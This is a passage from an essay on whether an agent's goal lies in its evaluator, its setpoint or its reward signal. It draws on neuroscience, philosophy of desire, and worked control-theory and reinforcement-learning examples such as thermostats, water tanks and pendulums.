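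This is why Byrnes denies that such an agent generally tries to maximise its reward signal. Suppose a child learns that eating sweets brings reward, and years later learns that certain signals in her brain accompany the same reward. This does not make her want the signals, because the thought of sweets already predicts the reward, which leaves no prediction error to correct. Reward itself may also gain some value. Byrnes thinks that nearly everyone has some desire to feel good, but that hardly anyone cares only about that.

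In a more elaborate version of the model, learned parts of the brain predict what a plan will lead to, such as how much food it will involve, and older circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem turn these predictions into a score. When a person is hungry, the circuits add points to plans that involve food, and when she is too full, they subtract points from them. She may predict the same meal at noon and at two o'clock but want it only at noon. Her beliefs about the world haven't changed, so this comes close to the route planner with a swapped evaluator.

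Byrnes regards it as almost a tautology that the brain chooses the more desirable of two available plans. If someone says she didn't want to exercise but did it anyway, he replies that she must have found a way of thinking about exercise that made it desirable on balance. He means that the desirability scores are actual parts of the brain's algorithm, so his claim would be false if the brain chose in some other way. This distinguishes it from the similar-sounding but empty claim that any stable system moves downhill on some function.

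### The case for a common currency

Chandra Sripada, who works in philosophy and psychiatry at the University of Michigan, has gathered evidence that the brain chooses between options by scoring them. His position, which he set out in 2025 and calls valuationism, holds that simple mental representations of expected value steer behaviour. In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making and intersystem competition*, Sripada (2026) defends its central claim, that people compare very different goods on a single scale. To serve as a currency, the scale has to show how much better one option is than another, not just rank them. It can also give a middle level the highest value, as when a certain degree of hydration has more value than anything above or below it.

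Part of his evidence comes from reinforcement learning. Algorithms that estimate value combine different kinds of reward, such as food and safety, into one number, and researchers have found signs of such algorithms in attention, working memory, the choice of actions and the control of effort. Brain imaging also supports his view, because activity in the ventral striatum and part of the frontal cortex rises with the expected value of food, money, attractive faces and social gains, and predicts how people will trade these goods against each other.

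Sripada also cites models of choice between options that differ in several ways, such as cars that vary in cost, safety and style. These models assume that people judge how much better one car is on each dimension and add up the advantages, and they predict both which option people choose and how long they take. His last argument is that a brain without a common scale would have to store and update many more values. Ten goods need ten values on a common scale, but 45 if the brain stores a separate exchange rate for every pair. For a hundred goods it would need 4,950 rates, and it would have to revise 99 of them whenever one good turned out to be worse than expected.

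Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)*, doubt that the brain represents value on such a scale. They accept that the activity of many neurons varies with subjective value, but a signal can vary with value without representing it. They also point out that some learning algorithms never assign values to actions. Policy-gradient methods store only a tendency to take each action, which they raise after good results and lower after bad ones. A program that learns rock-paper-scissors this way ends up playing each move a third of the time, but that frequency doesn't measure how good the move is.

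Sripada replies that the rewards used to adjust the tendencies are themselves a common currency, used while the agent learns and not when it chooses. This may save his claim about value, but it weakens the argument from choosing. If the scores affect only learning, changing the evaluator at the moment of choice would not change the decision. At most, the scores would explain how the agent came to have its goal.

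Sripada's treatment of mental shortcuts has a similar drawback. People often choose by a quick rule, such as comparing options on the most important feature and stopping if the difference is large enough. He concedes that someone who uses such a rule does not choose directly by overall value, but argues that the person uses value earlier, to pick the rule. The same solution applies to disagreements between systems in the brain. Suppose one system scores option A at 12 and option B at 4, while another only recommends B. Their outputs have no common scale, but the brain can estimate how well it does by trusting each system. In one set of experiments, people relied more on careful planning when more money was at stake, but only where planning made them more accurate. This suggests that they were weighing the benefits of planning, not just reacting to a larger prize.

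Choices that shift with the context raise a different difficulty. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, question whether any common currency exists, partly because one would seem to fix the rate at which people trade one attribute for another, and in practice that rate changes. For example, if employers divide evenly between Alice, who has a good personality, and Bob, who works hard, a third candidate who closely resembles Alice takes about half of her support and almost none of Bob's, so Bob now beats Alice by two to one. Sripada explains this by attention. When an employer thinks about personality, Alice and the similar candidate both gain points and split the wins, but when he thinks about hard work, only Bob gains. The explanation works, but it makes an option's score depend on what the agent happens to notice while deciding, so if goals are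 high scores, some goals may last only as long as the decision.

In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, a 2026 talk, Sripada himself locates an agent's ultimate aims in its reward function rather than in the learned evaluator. He calls the reward function the agent's "North Star", which establishes what the agent seeks for its own sake. An agent whose reward function favours cheese can choose grapes by accident or through ignorance, but not knowingly and competently, and value learning will not change what it is rewarded for. If that is right, the learned evaluator is more like a guide to reaching the goal.

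### Reward as evidence

Identifying the goal with reward is awkward, however. De Font-Reaulx points out that theorists need reward to be both a simple, innate signal that corrects value estimates and what the agent is ultimately trying to get. A burst of activity caused by sugar can correct value estimates, but it is a poor candidate for what the agent is ultimately after. Proving a theorem might be a better candidate, but no innate circuit detects proofs, so it can't be the signal.

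In his proposal, evidentialism about reward, reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity that he calls basic value. On this view, the mind uses the signals to estimate basic value, which is what it pursues. He compares reward with vision, in which signals from the retina help the brain judge how far away an object is. That judgement is about the distance, not the retina, and a value estimate is likewise about basic value, not the reward signal that informs it.

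In the formal version, an unknown parameter θ fixes the basic value of every outcome. The agent assigns probabilities to different settings of θ and estimates an option's value as the probability-weighted average over those settings. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that basic value depends on sweetness, which would make a doughnut worth 10, or on health, which would make it worth −2. Her estimate is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4. Then a month of doughnuts leaves her feeling ill, and she shifts to odds of three to one in favour of health. Her estimate falls to 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × (−2) = 1. She still pursues basic value, but her beliefs about which outcomes have it have changed.

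Ordinary temporal-difference learning will also reach the right values without calculating such probabilities, at least in simple settings, if the reward signal is correct on average. It will fail if the signal is systematically misleading, for example if basic value lies in healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar.

The proposal avoids the regress about where new goals come from, because the ultimate target never changes and so never has to be learned. It also explains why people can distrust their own rewards. Somebody who stimulates the reward circuits in her brain produces false evidence, which she can discount once she knows the source, as she would an optical illusion. Reasoning can also change a desire directly. A person who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, before any new reward arrives.

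It is harder to say what basic value is. De Font-Reaulx defines it by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size, and denies that anything in the world has to correspond to it. His example is Kurt, a man who optimises for holiness. Psychologists could explain everything Kurt does even if nothing is holy. But the explanation of false rewards seems to need more. An optical illusion about distance misleads because there is a fact about the distance. If there is no fact about how much basic value an outcome has, it is unclear what would make the stimulated signal inaccurate. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what, if anything, makes value estimates accurate. Until someone answers that question, his account explains how a mind treats its goal better than it explains what the goal is.

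### What a score leaves out

A common currency is useful because it leaves out where the points came from, but a goal is supposed to specify what the agent is aiming at. Suppose Ana and Ben are invited to dinner. Ana expects 6 points from the food and 2 from the company, while Ben expects 2 from the food and 6 from the company. Both score the dinner at 8 and an evening at home at 5, so both accept. Then the host tells them he has burnt the meal, which removes the points for food. The dinner is now worth 2 to Ana, who stays at home, and 6 to Ben, who still goes. They had different goals from the start, even though their totals were the same.

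The simplest reply is that a goal consists of the scored content together with its score. Ana's goal was to eat well, Ben's was to see people, and the numbers measure how much each mattered. John Pollock makes a similar distinction in *Evaluative Cognition*. He says an agent uses values to select its goals, and the goals are the types of situation it values. The philosopher Peter Carruthers takes a comparable view of desire in *Pleasure and Desire*, which summarizes part of his 2025 book. On his account, to desire something is to represent an action or outcome with pleasure built into the representation.

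This reply gives a score the content it lacks, but it makes almost everything a goal. Evaluators score means as well as ends, so a 20-dollar note and the walk to the cash machine would both count as goals. The scores can also conflict. In one of Byrnes's examples, a person wants to get an early start and also wants to keep her head on the pillow, and he thinks the same course of action can score well or badly depending on how she thinks about it. Carruthers distinguishes felt desires from goals and complains that many philosophers conflate them. *Pluralistic Attitude-Explanation and the Mechanisms of Intentional Action* is more sceptical still, arguing that it is far from obvious where beliefs, desires and intentions belong in scientific models of decision-making, and that there are several ways to match them to those models.

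Alternatively, the goal might be high value itself. This is close to de Font-Reaulx's conclusion that every motivational state aims at the same thing. On this view, Ana and Ben share a goal but disagree about which evenings serve it. This reply gives each agent a single, stable goal and explains why people can trade anything for anything else. But it makes the goal much less informative, because knowing that Ana is after value does not help predict whether she will go to the dinner.

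It also has trouble explaining why someone would object to a change in their evaluator. Byrnes says that he would not mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but would mind very much if his brain gradually made him stop loving his children. If he wanted only high scores, he should not care where they came from, as long as he could still get them. De Font-Reaulx could answer that Byrnes takes his children to have great basic value, so the change would make his estimates less accurate. That is a reasonable answer, but it relies on Byrnes's judgement about his children in particular, which is what he wants to protect.

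Both replies assume the agent already has a list of options to score. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz argued in 2025 that people's values lie partly in how they draw up the list. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer believes in the dietary laws, and nothing in her conscious feelings supports them. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", where someone else might ask "spicy or not?". The question affects what she eats.

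Aronowitz contrasts Masha with a robot built to escape from hedge mazes. Its designer can use the rewards and the amount of computing required to work out the best way for it to divide up the maze. A robot that only walks through needs a floor plan, while one that trims the hedges also has to represent their height. The divisions show what each robot is for, but they add nothing to its rewards. People's divisions have other sources, including habit, culture and language. In one experiment, participants watched films of people moving about and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press when someone changed direction, which matches a difference in how the two languages use verbs of motion. Aronowitz concludes that people's divisions reflect more than current rewards and are part of valuing.

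The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second, since French speakers may notice turns without caring about them. The second half rests more on examples such as Hamza, who always picks the option that is best for birds. He sorts windows into single-glazed and double-glazed and buys double, because they are slightly safer for birds. He knows that a visible coating matters much more, but he never thinks of sorting windows that way. On Aronowitz's account, if Hamza regularly fails to draw the distinctions that matter to birds, he is ambivalent about them. Someone who thinks the evaluator holds the goal would say that he cares about birds but plans badly. If a friend mentions coatings and he exchanges the windows at once, his goal was probably intact and he had just overlooked the coating. If he agrees with the friend but then makes the same kind of mistake with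 the garden fence, ambivalence looks like the better description.

*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) treats goals and ways of dividing up experience as interdependent, since an agent's categories separate what is relevant to its goals from what is not. Even on a more cautious reading, the evaluator alone cannot determine what the agent does. For example, a route planner that scores routes by their sea views will never choose the coast road if that road is not on its list of options.

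### Evaluation or command

People also disagree about what the score means to the mind that uses it. Psychologists use the word valence for the pleasant or unpleasant side of feelings such as pain, fear and joy, and many of them think that valence is the scale on which people and animals compare options intuitively. According to evaluativism, positive valence represents something as good, while according to imperativism, it is a command. Luca Barlassina and Max Hayward, the main defenders of imperativism, think that a pleasant experience commands "more of me!" and an unpleasant one commands "less of me!", where "me" is the experience itself.

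Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, argues for evaluativism. When someone eats an apple and enjoys it more than she expected, her brain raises the value it has stored for apples. This works because pleasure carries information about what is good for the organism. Carruthers infers that valence at least represents value. He thinks this is enough to explain both learning and choice, so there is no need to add a command. He also thinks imperativism makes wrong predictions. A command should appear in brain regions that prepare actions or maintain active goals, but researchers find valence mostly in other networks. And if the horror of a road accident were a command to reduce that horror, people should look away, but many stare.

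These last two arguments are weaker than they look. A command that specifies no movement need not be located where the brain plans movements. As for the accident, Carruthers himself holds that feelings trigger urges to act that are separate from their valence, as when curiosity makes people look more closely. An imperativist could say that one of these urges keeps people staring while the valence commands them to look away. The argument from learning is stronger, but it shows only that valence represents value, which an imperativist can accept. Carruthers acknowledges that valence could both represent value and issue a command, but holds that imperativists must show that the command is needed.

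If imperativism is right, an evaluative state itself comes close to being a goal, because it is a command to bring something about, which the agent can carry out or fail to. The drawback is that the command concerns an experience. Someone running from a bear would be trying to have less fear, and would be getting away from the bear as a means to that. Carruthers objects that if valence underlies all decisions, everyone would always be acting for the sake of their own experiences.

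If evaluativism is right, the frightened person's evaluation is about the bear, which seems more plausible. But a representation of the bear as bad can only be accurate or inaccurate, so it is not something she can achieve. On Carruthers's account, valence motivates indirectly, by influencing a decision that produces an intention to act, and the intention specifies getting away. Existing goals also influence the evaluation, since progress towards them feels good and obstacles feel bad. The evaluator would then help select her goals and respond to them without containing them.

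## The view that each can be turned into the other

Grading outcomes and specifying a target may be two ways of describing the same machine, even though an agent seems to need a separate state for each if an evaluator can select goals without containing them. A thermostat set to 20 degrees heats a cold room, but it could equally be described as scoring every temperature, giving 20 the highest score, and acting to raise the score. Likewise, a program that moves towards whatever it rates highest could be described as having a setpoint where its ratings peak. On this view, neither the evaluation nor the setpoint is more truly the goal, just as neither 20 degrees Celsius nor 68 Fahrenheit is more truly the temperature of a glass of water.

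Much of the vocabulary translates. Vernade and colleagues point out that the rewards reinforcement learners maximise are the costs control engineers minimise, with the sign changed. In simple systems, we can work out whether the goals translate too.

### From a setpoint to a value function

Take a well-insulated room at temperature x. At each step a heater adds u degrees, or removes them if u is negative, so the next temperature is

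x′ = x + u

The setpoint is 20, and each step adds a penalty of (x − 20)² + u², where the first term is for being away from 20 and the second is for the effort of getting there. The value of a temperature is minus the total penalty still to come under the best rule for choosing u. This total is finite without a discount because a room at 20 needs no further effort.

Write d for x − 20. Doubling d and every later action would quadruple every cost, so the value should have the form −pd² for some positive number p. The Bellman equation then becomes

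pd² = the minimum over u of [d² + u² + p(d + u)²]

The bracket is smallest where its slope, 2u + 2p(d + u), is zero, which gives u = −pd / (1 + p). Substituting this into the bracket gives p = 1 + p / (1 + p), or p² − p − 1 = 0. The positive solution is 1.618, the golden ratio, so

V(x) = −1.618(x − 20)²

u = −0.618(x − 20)

The value peaks at the setpoint, and the best action is the control error, 20 − x, multiplied by 0.618, which makes this a proportional controller. Each step removes about 62 per cent of the remaining error, so from 17 degrees the first step adds 1.85 and reaches 18.85. Somebody who saw only the temperature and the heat could not tell whether the controller subtracts readings from 20 or works out which action has the highest value.

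Vernade and colleagues also link the two through Lyapunov functions. To prove that a loop will settle at its target, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and never rises while the loop runs. Such functions are usually hard to find, but in problems like this one the value with its sign changed is a Lyapunov function. At 17 degrees the remaining cost is 14.56. The first step accounts for 12.44 of that and brings the room to 18.85 degrees, where the remaining cost is 2.12. The value therefore measures how far the room is from its setpoint by the cost of getting there.

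The translation works for the true value function, but a learner's estimate of it may be wrong. Bradtke, in *Reinforcement Learning Applied to Linear Quadratic Regulation*, studied the same system with a setpoint of 0 and a discount of 0.9, which lowers the best gain to about 0.59. Bradtke found that, depending on its initial estimates, an algorithm that tries to learn the best action values directly can settle on either of two solutions, only one of which is correct. In the incorrect solution, the setpoint is the worst-rated state and the resulting rule is u = 1.7x, so an error of 1 degree grows to 2.7 degrees at the next step. The temporal-difference errors are zero in both solutions, so the learner has no sign that its estimates favour moving away from the setpoint.

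### A room that loses heat

The insulated room is a special case because staying at the setpoint costs nothing. Now let x be the room's warmth above the temperature outdoors, and let a tenth of that warmth escape at each step:

x′ = 0.9x + u

The penalty at each step is (x − 10)² + 25u², so the reference is 10 and fuel use is penalised heavily. The heater can never stop, so the total penalty is infinite, and the controller minimises the average penalty per step instead.

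To hold the room at x, the heater has to replace 0.1x at every step. The cost per step is then (x − 10)² + 25(0.1x)², or (x − 10)² + 0.25x². The cost is lowest at x = 8, where the heater adds 0.8 and the cost is 4 + 16 = 20. At x = 10, it would be 25. The best controller therefore lets the room settle at 8.

The value function needs some care, since an infinite total cannot rank anything. The usual substitute is the undiscounted relative value function, which adds up how far future costs depart from the average of 20 and reverses the sign. To calculate it, measure everything from the resting point, with z = x − 8 and v = u − 0.8. Then z′ = 0.9z + v, and the cost of a step becomes

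20 + z² + 25v² + 40(z′ − z)

The 20 is the average cost. Over a whole run, the last term adds up to 40 times the final z minus the initial z. The final z is 0, so the sum is −40z, where z is the starting point. That leaves z² + 25v², which has the same form as the cost in the insulated room. Its smallest total is pz², where p² + 3.75p − 25 = 0, so p is about 3.465. Adding the two parts and reversing the sign gives

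V(x) = 40(x − 8) − 3.465(x − 8)²

The slope is zero where x − 8 = 40 / 6.93, so the highest-valued state is about 13.8. The best rule is u = 0.8 − 0.11(x − 8).

The reference temperature is 10 degrees, the room settles at 8, and the value function peaks at 13.8. A room at 13.8 is too warm, but it contains heat that the heater doesn't have to supply, and this outweighs the discomfort. The controller lets the temperature fall to 12.6 at the next step and eventually to 8, where the value is about 115 lower. Someone who mistook the peak for the setpoint would be off by almost 4 degrees.

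The best rule can also be written as u = 0.11(15.3 − x), so an ordinary proportional controller set to 15.3 would give exactly the same commands. With a discount of 0.9, the room instead settles at about 6.5 and the value peaks at about 12.7, because heating uses fuel now and brings much of its benefit later.

A proportional controller can also fall short because it is too simple. The one in *Physical AI* (2026), for example, drives a robot up a slope more slowly than its reference speed. Integral action corrects that kind of shortfall. In the leaky room it would also bring the warmth up to 10, but the average cost would rise from 20 to 25, because the shortfall there is part of the best solution.

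Someone who thinks the two descriptions are equivalent can reasonably reply that the term 40(z′ − z) only moves costs between steps, so removing it doesn't change which rule is best. The remaining cost, (x − 8)² + 25(u − 0.8)², is that of a controller with a setpoint of 8, and the new value function peaks at 8. Kordabad and Gros (2021) set out the general result in *Verification of Dissipativity and Evaluation of Storage Function in Economic Nonlinear MPC*. If a problem meets a condition called dissipativity, minimising its running cost leads to the same policy as tracking its lowest-cost steady state. They also show that Q-learning, a method for learning the best action values, can find the function that converts one problem into the other, which in this example is 40(x − 8).

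This restores the match, but the same behaviour then fits one value function that peaks at 13.8 and another that peaks at 8. It also removes the reference of 10, so the two descriptions predict the same temperature now but different ones if the fuel penalty changes. After recalculating its rule, the original controller would settle at 10 if the penalty fell from 25 to zero, and at 5 if it rose to 100. A controller with a setpoint of 8 would keep tracking 8 in both cases. Not every problem meets the condition. If a heater were efficient only at full power, the best policy might be to cycle it on and off, leaving no steady state to track.

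### From a value function to a setpoint

In *Where do goals come from?*, Rolf and Asada (2014) claim that goals can be extracted from any reward or value function, though this reverse translation looks harder because a value function may have no obvious target. They wanted robots to develop their own goals, which designers normally write by hand. They define a goal as a set of world states that the agent desires to achieve by its own action and that are interchangeable for its purposes. They add that an agent with a goal also needs to detect what its actions have achieved, in terms that it can compare with the goal. The goal and the detected result are the two inputs of a comparator.

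Their method, latent goal analysis, applies to a problem with one step. The agent is in a context c, takes an action a, and receives a reward r(c, a). The method looks for a function h that turns contexts into goals and a function f that turns actions into outcomes, so that

r(c, a) = −‖h(c) − f(a)‖² + e₁(c) + e₂(a)

The first term is minus the squared distance between goal and outcome. Of the other two, one depends only on the context and one only on the action. Expanding the square gives a part that depends only on the goal, a part that depends only on the outcome, and twice the product of goal and outcome. The context and action terms can absorb the first two parts, so only the product has to match the way context and action interact in the reward. Rolf and Asada represent this interaction as a matrix and factor it into a goal part and an outcome part, which is always possible. Keeping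 only the largest components gives goals with few dimensions. With suitable features of contexts and actions, the formula can approximate any continuous reward function.

The leftovers are a weakness, though. Suppose that the reward is the context multiplied by the action, so an action of 10 in context 3 earns 30. Multiplying out confirms that

ca = −½(c − a)² + ½c² + ½a²

The latent goal in context 3 is an action of 3. But the leftover ½a² rewards larger actions by more than the penalty for overshooting the goal, so the best action is the largest one available. An agent that pursued its latent goal would earn only 9.

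The goal is also not unique. The same reward can be written as 2c times a/2, which puts the goal in context 3 at an action of 12. Rolf and Asada acknowledge that there are infinitely many solutions and choose the one with the smallest leftovers, which here gives 3. This convention is sensible, but its result depends on the units. Recording the actions in units half the size would move the goal to 1.5 of the old units, without any change to the agent or the reward.

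The method also requires the values in advance. It can analyse action values as easily as immediate rewards, but another method has to calculate how the current action affects later rewards.

Rolf and Asada tested it on a log of 1.6 million visits to Yahoo's front page. The task was to choose which news article to feature, given 116 facts about each visitor. By their estimate, the learned goals produced more than 2.3 times as many clicks as a random choice, compared with slightly more than 2.15 for a standard method. Most of the gain came from popularity, since a version with no goals, which ranked articles by their general appeal, reached 2.06. But leaving that ranking out made no difference to the result, so the goals did not depend on it.

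In another experiment, a simulated arm with three joints received a reward for producing a visually striking image. An image is more striking when the hand and an object are closer together. From this reward alone, the method learned a goal that encoded the object's position and an outcome that encoded the hand's. A motor-learning program then used the goal and outcome to control the arm, which eventually touched the object every time. This is impressive because the reward wasn't defined in terms of reaching. But the inputs already included the coordinates of the hand and the object, and Rolf and Asada chose the number of goal dimensions themselves. The reward also peaks where the hand meets the object, so it suits the method much better than ca does.

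Revealing a goal by rewriting a reward this way doesn't show that the agent uses that goal. The arm did use the recovered goal, because its motor program took that goal as input. But in the multiplication example, a learner could always choose the best action without computing the latent goal.

### Signed errors and scalar scores

Even when the setpoint and the peak coincide, a control error gives the direction of the deviation, which a score does not. In the insulated room, 17 and 23 degrees both have a value of −14.56. Their control errors are 3 and −3, so the comparator distinguishes a room that needs heating from one that needs cooling. Rolf and Asada describe a common belief that control problems supply "directional information" while reinforcement learning supplies only the size of an error.

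The value function as a whole does contain the direction, because it slopes upwards at 17 and downwards at 23. To find it, the agent has to compare neighbouring states, predict the effects of its actions with a model, or try things out. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the slope by giving the policy the direction in which the distance to the goal changes fastest. The supporting proof assumes that there is no drift, meaning that nothing moves unless the agent acts. It does not yet cover gravity or friction, although experiments that include them gave results consistent with the theory.

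In the leaky room, the slope of the value gives the right direction for the heater's push, but drift can still move the room the other way. At a warmth of 10, the value slopes upwards towards 13.8, and the best action is to heat by 0.58. But the room loses 1 degree in the same step, so it cools to 9.58.

A signed error works only if the controller responds to it in the right direction. A thermostat's designer makes sure that a positive error turns on the heat. *An approach to synaptic learning for autonomous motor control* (Verduzco-Flores, Dorrell and DeSchutter, 2020) describes simulated neural networks that learn the right direction from how each command affects the errors that follow. Their learning rules work only if each command always pushes a given error in the same direction. This condition fails for a pendulum that can swing full circle. Angles of 359 degrees and 1 degree are only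 2 degrees apart, but the comparator computes a difference of 358 and sends the pendulum the long way round.

Scores also give little guidance near the peak. Wang, Zheng and Lin (2024), in *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards*, trained a simulated car to keep a set gap behind another car travelling at constant speed. The reward penalised the squared error in the gap, the effort, and jerky acceleration. As in the insulated room, holding the target incurs no penalty, and the mathematically best controller had almost no lasting error. The trained controller settled 27 centimetres off, although its total penalty was only about 1 per cent higher. Under the squared penalty, a 27-centimetre error added roughly 0.0001 per step, so correcting it would have gained little.

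Wang and colleagues then added a penalty for accumulated error, an idea borrowed from integral action, and the error fell below 1 centimetre. *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems* (2022) instead puts the integral action in the controller and reports that this reduced lasting error by up to 52 per cent. Both methods restore the signal that a comparator provides, so the translation between scores and setpoints is less exact in trained systems than in the algebra.

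In *Actor-Critic Models of Animal Control*, Florentin Wörgötter says that maximising return and minimising disturbances to a feedback loop are "in most cases not equivalent". Usually only one solution gives the highest return, but many may keep disturbances to a minimum. One of Wörgötter's robots starts with a reflex to back away when it touches an obstacle. It gradually learns to turn away earlier, when its range finder detects the obstacle, and it stops learning once it no longer touches anything. It receives no rewards, and any route that avoids obstacles is as good as any other.

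That difference may come from the choice of reward, since a reward of −1 for every collision and 0 otherwise would also make all the safe routes equally good. Wörgötter concedes that the direction of the robot's reflex contains an implicit evaluation, because the robot treats contact as bad by backing away. But the robot never forecasts a return. One can write a value function for the robot without finding anything inside it that computes that function, just as one can write a latent goal for any reward.

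### Value functions that take a target

Some learners have both a target and a value estimate. A goal-conditioned value function, V(s, g), is the expected return from state s when the target is g. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) uses a common reward, −1 for each step spent away from the target and 0 once there. With a discount of 0.9, a state three steps away has a best possible value of −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = −2.71. Each number of steps gives a different best possible value, so that value measures how far the state is from the target.

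The target itself can be a set of such distances. In *Dual Goal Representations*, Park, Mann and Levine (2025) represent a goal by how long it takes to reach it from every other state, much as one could identify an underground station by the number of stops from every other station. They prove that these distances are enough to recover the best policy for reaching the goal. The representation leaves out irrelevant details, such as noise in a picture of the goal. The method consistently improved performance in experiments on 20 simulated tasks.

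Probably the best case for treating values and targets as interchangeable is that a complete set of value estimates can serve as a setpoint. But a single estimate isn't enough to identify a target. Many stations are three stops away, so a passenger who knew only that number would not know where to get off.

Giving the value function a target also does not guarantee that the agent will pursue it. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (2026) offers a test, calling a policy consistent if it is better at achieving a goal when aiming for that goal than when aiming for another. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a target input lets people steer a robot at run time, but only if the robot's training covered the goals it will have to reach.

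Zhang, Mattsson and Wigren (2023), in *Aiding reinforcement learning for set point control*, show how this can go wrong. They used two water tanks. A pump fills the upper tank, which drains into the lower one, and the task is to hold the water in the lower tank at a requested level. The value function takes the state of the tanks and the requested level as inputs, and the reward is minus the distance between the actual and requested levels. The policy is a neural network trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

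In simulation, the learner needed 20,000 to 25,000 samples to match a roughly tuned proportional controller. On the real tanks, it still failed after 15,000. After the first 5,000, it seemed to have settled on running the pump at full power whatever level Zhang and colleagues requested. The requested level was an input to the value function and determined the reward, but it made no difference to the pump, so by the consistency test it was not yet a goal for this policy.

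Zhang and colleagues then added the output of the proportional controller to that of the neural network. The combined system responded to the requested level from the start and improved with training, both in simulation and on the real tanks. They think this worked mainly because it gave the learner data from a wider range of water levels. When the pump was always at full power, small random changes to its voltage had little effect on the water, so the learner learned almost nothing from them. The signed error was useful partly because it produced data for learning better values. They also note that conventional feedback control can handle these tanks well without learning.

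### Evaluators that choose setpoints

Other systems put the two parts in separate layers, like the vat of bacteria whose learner chose the target temperatures. In many factories an optimiser chooses the setpoint, but its model of the plant may differ from the controller's, and it may choose a setpoint that the plant cannot reach. *Model Predictive Control for setpoint tracking* (2024) describes a controller that then steers the plant to the reachable steady state with the lowest "offset cost", a function that penalises distance from the setpoint. Two controllers with the same setpoint but different offset costs could settle at different steady states. Even a tracking controller may therefore need a way to rank the alternatives when it cannot reach its setpoint.

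Verduzco-Flores and colleagues used a layered design to solve the swinging pendulum problem. Their network receives a desired angle and learns how valuable each combination of actual and desired angle is. That value trains another part of the network to choose a target for the feedback controller that moves the pendulum. The same part also learns to choose a way of measuring the angle that keeps the jump from 359 to 0 degrees off the shortest path. After training, the value was highest where the actual and desired angles matched, and the network set the controller's target close to the desired angle wherever the pendulum was.

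This network has two setpoints. The desired angle comes from outside and defines success, and the network learns to set the controller's target so as to reach that angle. The value connects the two by indicating which targets lead to the desired angle. If someone changes the desired angle, the trained network sets a new target without further learning. If someone erased the value estimates after training but kept the learned connections, the pendulum should still reach the desired angle. The desired angle is therefore the better candidate for the network's goal. The design was not noticeably better than an ordinary actor–critic that set the turning force directly, but Verduzco-Flores and colleagues hope to stack many such layers, much as Powers stacked his loops.

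Vernade and colleagues found a clearer benefit with their running robot. They trained one policy to choose the force at each joint and another to choose a target angle, which a feedback controller then pursued. When they halved the friction in the joints, the first policy did much worse because the forces it had learned were now wrong. The second policy's target angles were still suitable, but the fixed feedback controller could not reach them well. Once the controller could adapt, the robot ran well again with the same target-angle policy. A setpoint can therefore remain useful after the means of reaching it have changed.

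In these designs, a person still supplies the reward or the final target. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) proposes an agent that chooses its own goal, a state g, and rewards itself only for being in that state. An ordinary value function, V(s, g), scores its progress towards g. A higher-level function, which Gershman calls a subjective function, scores possible goals and depends on what the agent has learned.

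He suggests using the expected sum of future temporal-difference errors, which works out as

U = V − V̂

where V is the value the agent would actually obtain by pursuing the goal and V̂ is its current estimate. Suppose that an agent expects 0.9 from a familiar maze and would get 0.9, while it expects 0.2 from an unfamiliar one and would get 0.6. The scores are 0 and 0.4, so it chooses the unfamiliar maze. When it has mastered that maze, its estimate rises to 0.6, the score falls to 0, and it looks for something else. An agent that simply maximised value would keep returning to the familiar maze.

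Gershman sees the same separation between choosing a goal and pursuing it in children's play. In one experiment, children told to fetch a pencil from a wall mostly took one within easy reach, while children invited to make a game of it tended to jump for a higher one. Jumping is a poor way to get a pencil, but it is efficient if the goal is to get a high one. The theory's main difficulty is that the agent needs to predict V before it has learned to reach the goal. Gershman says the framework is not yet a practical algorithm and leaves open how well it would work with a very large number of possible goals.

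In this agent, g has most of the features of a setpoint. It specifies a state that the agent can reach or fail to reach, and it directs action while the agent holds it. The subjective function does none of this directly, but it determines which g the agent adopts and when the agent drops it. The agent's real goal could therefore be described as being pleasantly surprised, with the mazes only as means, but that would explain only why it changes mazes, not which way it turns inside one.

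Gershman acknowledges that one can always rewrite such an agent as an ordinary reinforcement learner with a single reward function, by treating its internal condition as part of the state, so the layers are optional in that sense. He thinks they help because an agent that has settled on a goal can plan over far fewer possibilities. But it may keep pursuing that goal after a better one has appeared, as people often do. A single-layer agent that recalculated everything at each step would switch immediately, so an experimenter could tell the two apart by offering the agent something better halfway through the maze.

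## The view that value estimates are only predictions

As Gershman's agent masters a maze, its value estimate rises until it matches what the agent actually gets there. A forecast should behave this way, and perhaps a value estimate is only a forecast. It helps the agent learn by predicting reward, much as a weather forecast helps a farmer decide when to sow. The farmer's goal is the harvest, and on this view the agent's goal, if it has one, also lies outside its critic, the part that estimates value.

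### Two ways to close a gap

A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 17 has a control error of 3. A learner that expected a return of 10 from some state, and now has better information pointing to 6, has a temporal-difference error of −4. Both systems reduce their error, but the thermostat keeps its setpoint fixed and heats the room, whereas the learner lowers its original estimate toward 6.

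The training mathematics has the same asymmetry. In *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), the critic's task is to minimise half the squared gap between the return and the estimate:

½(G − V(s))²

The learning rule reduces the difference between the return G and the critic's estimate V(s) by moving V(s) towards G. Moving G towards V(s) would also reduce it, but the rule computes gradients only for the critic's own parameters, so G stays fixed. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* describes a similar process in animals, which adjust their expectations to the rewards they get.

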